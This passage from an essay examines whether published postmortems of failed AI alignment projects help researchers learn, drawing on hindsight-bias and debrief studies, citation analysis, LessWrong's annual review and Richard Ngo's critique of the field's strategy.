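A related experiment from 1977 is closer to what researchers do. Participants judged how likely the first result of a scientific experiment was to recur, and those who were told that the result had happened were more confident than those who only imagined it. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a repeat with 608 people found the same thing, with an average effect of *d* = 0.40. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

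*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

An effect of 0.40 is moderate. The bias seems real, but the failed replications are a reason not to treat it as large or inevitable.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger of hindsight bias as underestimating how much there is to learn. Someone who feels that a failure was predictable has no reason to ask why nobody predicted it. The critics who called Redwood's result wholly unsurprising may have been right about the literature, but they wrote after the result was public, as did Steinhardt when he defended the choice of problem.

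The best protection is a forecast written down in advance. A registered report in effect includes one, because researchers fix the hypothesis and the test before they have the data. Few alignment postmortems have anything comparable. Søren Elverlin gave his startup a 20% chance of success before it failed, so its failure shouldn't have surprised him much. ARC also made a forecast about ELK, but didn't return to it in its report on the prize.

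### Causes that a team could fix

Postmortems also tend to focus on causes the writers could have done something about. Redwood blamed its instructions to contractors, how rarely it retrained and its choice of task. Conjecture blamed too much polishing, and Adam Shimi blamed his advertising. Only one of the four explanations DeepMind's team offered for its result suggested a fundamental problem with sparse autoencoders.

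Postmortems have a good reason to focus on fixable causes. They are supposed to help with the next project, and "the problem was too hard" or "we were unlucky" gives nobody anything to do. A fixable cause is also more comfortable, because it lets a team keep its faith in the method. But fixable mistakes didn't necessarily decide the outcome. Shimi's program, for example, could easily have scored zero out of five even with perfect advertising.

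Comparing failed projects with successful ones would help show why projects fail. Most research, including research that succeeds, involves rushed decisions and changes of plan. If successful teams retrained their classifiers as rarely as Redwood did, rare retraining probably wasn't why its project failed. This comparison needs honest accounts of successful projects, but researchers have even less reason to write those, and papers about successful projects seldom mention what went wrong.

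MIRI's leaders avoided this bias in 2020 by leaving the cause open, but that gave other researchers little to act on.

### Debriefs help teams, but a document isn't a debrief

There is good evidence that people improve when they discuss what they have just done. Armies, hospitals and flight crews use *debriefs*, in which a team reviews a task soon after finishing it and works out what to do differently next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average debriefed person or team ahead of about 75% of those who had no debrief. Keiser and Arthur (2021) analyzed 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79. Both figures could be inflated if studies that found no effect went unpublished.

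Evidence that team debriefs help may not apply to published postmortems, because the members of a debriefed team all took part in the work they are discussing. They usually repeat a similar task soon afterwards, so they can try the new approach and see whether it helps. If someone's account is vague, a colleague can ask what they meant, and because the conversation is private, team members can say that a manager made a bad decision.

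A reader of a forum post has none of these advantages. Ziegler's readers weren't about to build another injury classifier, so they had to guess which of his lessons applied to their own work. Public documents also tend to leave people out, as Matolcsi's posts and Redwood's retrospective did.

So the debrief studies support a narrower conclusion, that a team probably learns something if it discusses the project before writing about it. Publication might increase that learning by forcing the team to be precise, or reduce it by making the team cautious. No study in either analysis is known to have tested whether strangers do better research after reading about a failure.

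The closest thing to a design for testing whether such accounts help concerns AI readers. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that scientists once had a sensible reason not to record failures, because finding the record could take more effort than repeating the experiment, but that language models have removed this reason by making it easy to search huge numbers of reports. Lee proposes asking several models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials. Some would see no other information, some would see related successes or failures, and some would also see an analysis of why the failures happened.

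Lee expects the last group to do best and warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than silence. The proposed analysis separates flawed methods, sound experiments with null results, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. This resembles the distinction between negative and inconclusive results, and most of the alignment cases would fall into the third category. The paper contains no experiments, so Lee's prediction is a reasonable guess for now. A version of the study with alignment researchers could give half of a set of new teams the relevant postmortems before they plan their projects, but it would need more teams than the field is likely to spare.

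### Why links and citations don't settle it

Without an experiment, people often count links and citations, which show that someone came across a document and thought it worth mentioning, but not what they did as a result.

*Did AI get more negative recently?* (Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier scheme that sorts citations by whether the cited work serves as background, supplies a method or data, or provides a comparison. Only citations for a method or data clearly show that the new project depended on the old one. Most links to Redwood's retrospective seem to be background.

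A report can even get fewer citations because it changed its readers' decisions. Suppose ten groups read DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders, and eight cancel their plans. Those eight publish nothing on the subject, so they never cite the report. The two that carry on probably do cite it, if only to disagree. The report would then have two citations, both from groups it failed to persuade.

Citations are also a poor guide to quality. Nine of the ten most cited papers that McGreivy and Hakim checked used a weak baseline. Critical papers do get cited, however. Beese and colleagues trained a model to classify more than 41,000 papers on machine learning and language processing, and found that papers mainly criticizing existing work received more citations than those extending it. But a paper criticizing a well-known method differs from a team's account of its own failed project, which may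 concern a method nobody else has used.

Surveying researchers would be more direct. Moniz and colleagues got answers about 544 of 794 grant applications by sending reminders and paying $10 to $25 for a completed survey. An organization that funds alignment research could ask its applicants what became of each project, whether they wrote it up, and whether an earlier failure had changed their plans. The answers would be subject to hindsight bias too, but would cover projects that were never published.

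### LessWrong's annual review

Each year, LessWrong users nominate posts that are about a year old or more, review them, and vote on which were the most valuable. Authors can review their own posts, and by then they know whether anyone used the idea. A postmortem can't include that information on the day it comes out.

*Causal scrubbing* (2022), a Redwood post, presented a method for rigorously testing explanations of how a neural network works. The method takes activations that should make no difference if the explanation is correct and replaces them with activations from other inputs. If the network's behavior changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. About a year later, Buck Shlegeris still thought the work was a solid contribution, but he considered its main product to be negative results about interpretability. Those results had led Redwood to abandon its interpretability work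 within months but, as far as he could tell, had hardly affected anyone else.

He suspected this was partly because the method was annoying to set up and made researchers' explanations look bad, so few people had a reason to use it. Counting links would not have revealed any of this, and the original post couldn't have included it. His review is also unusually clear evidence that a negative result changed a decision, though only within the organization that produced it.

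Readers' reviews are useful in a different way, because they can cover what a lab did after its retrospective. One reader, reviewing Ziegler's retrospective, praised Redwood for not insisting on a positive story and had the impression that it hadn't overstated its results in the same way since. If that's right, admitting the mistake publicly may have helped the lab avoid repeating it, but other things about Redwood changed in those years too. The contest participant's account of ELK was also a review written after the event.

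The review works best for posts that were already popular, because users have to remember a post to nominate it. An obscure account of a student's failed project is unlikely to be nominated. Voters also judge how valuable a post was, so a well-written account of a badly run experiment can do well.

### Retrospectives of the whole field

Some authors look back at alignment research as a whole. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that much of the community made serious strategic errors and is "doing very badly at learning from the past decade". He thinks its biggest mistake was failing to see that science advances by developing new concepts that eventually replace old ones. In his view, alignment researchers spent too much effort winning over skeptics in mainstream machine learning, and he has counted his own past support for this among the mistakes.

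Ngo thinks people are now repeating four errors: trying to get the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable, trusting Anthropic too much, and giving up clear thinking about politics in order to fit in.

Project postmortems have little to contribute on three of these, which concern politics and trust. They bear more directly on the choice of research, where they complicate his argument. MIRI's 2017 program and ARC's work on heuristic arguments both tried to develop new concepts outside mainstream machine learning. MIRI largely gave up on its program, and a former ARC researcher saw almost no chance that ARC's work would achieve its main goals. Neither case refutes Ngo, since new concepts may take decades and MIRI never explained what went wrong. But anyone who wants more research of this kind should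 draw on the project record to say what the next attempt would do differently.

One reader replied at length, trying to work out what the community could have done instead. The reader went through the power struggles at OpenAI, the labs' published safety commitments and a chart comparing their models, and couldn't find a workable alternative to relying on Anthropic. The reader argued that before blaming people for underestimating their power, Ngo would have to rule out the possibility that too few people in the labs shared their concerns to win these fights.

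This disagreement is harder to settle than one about a single project. Redwood could have retrained its classifier more often and measured the result, but nobody can rerun the decade with a different strategy. Everyone judging those choices now also knows what happened to OpenAI, but the people who made them didn't.
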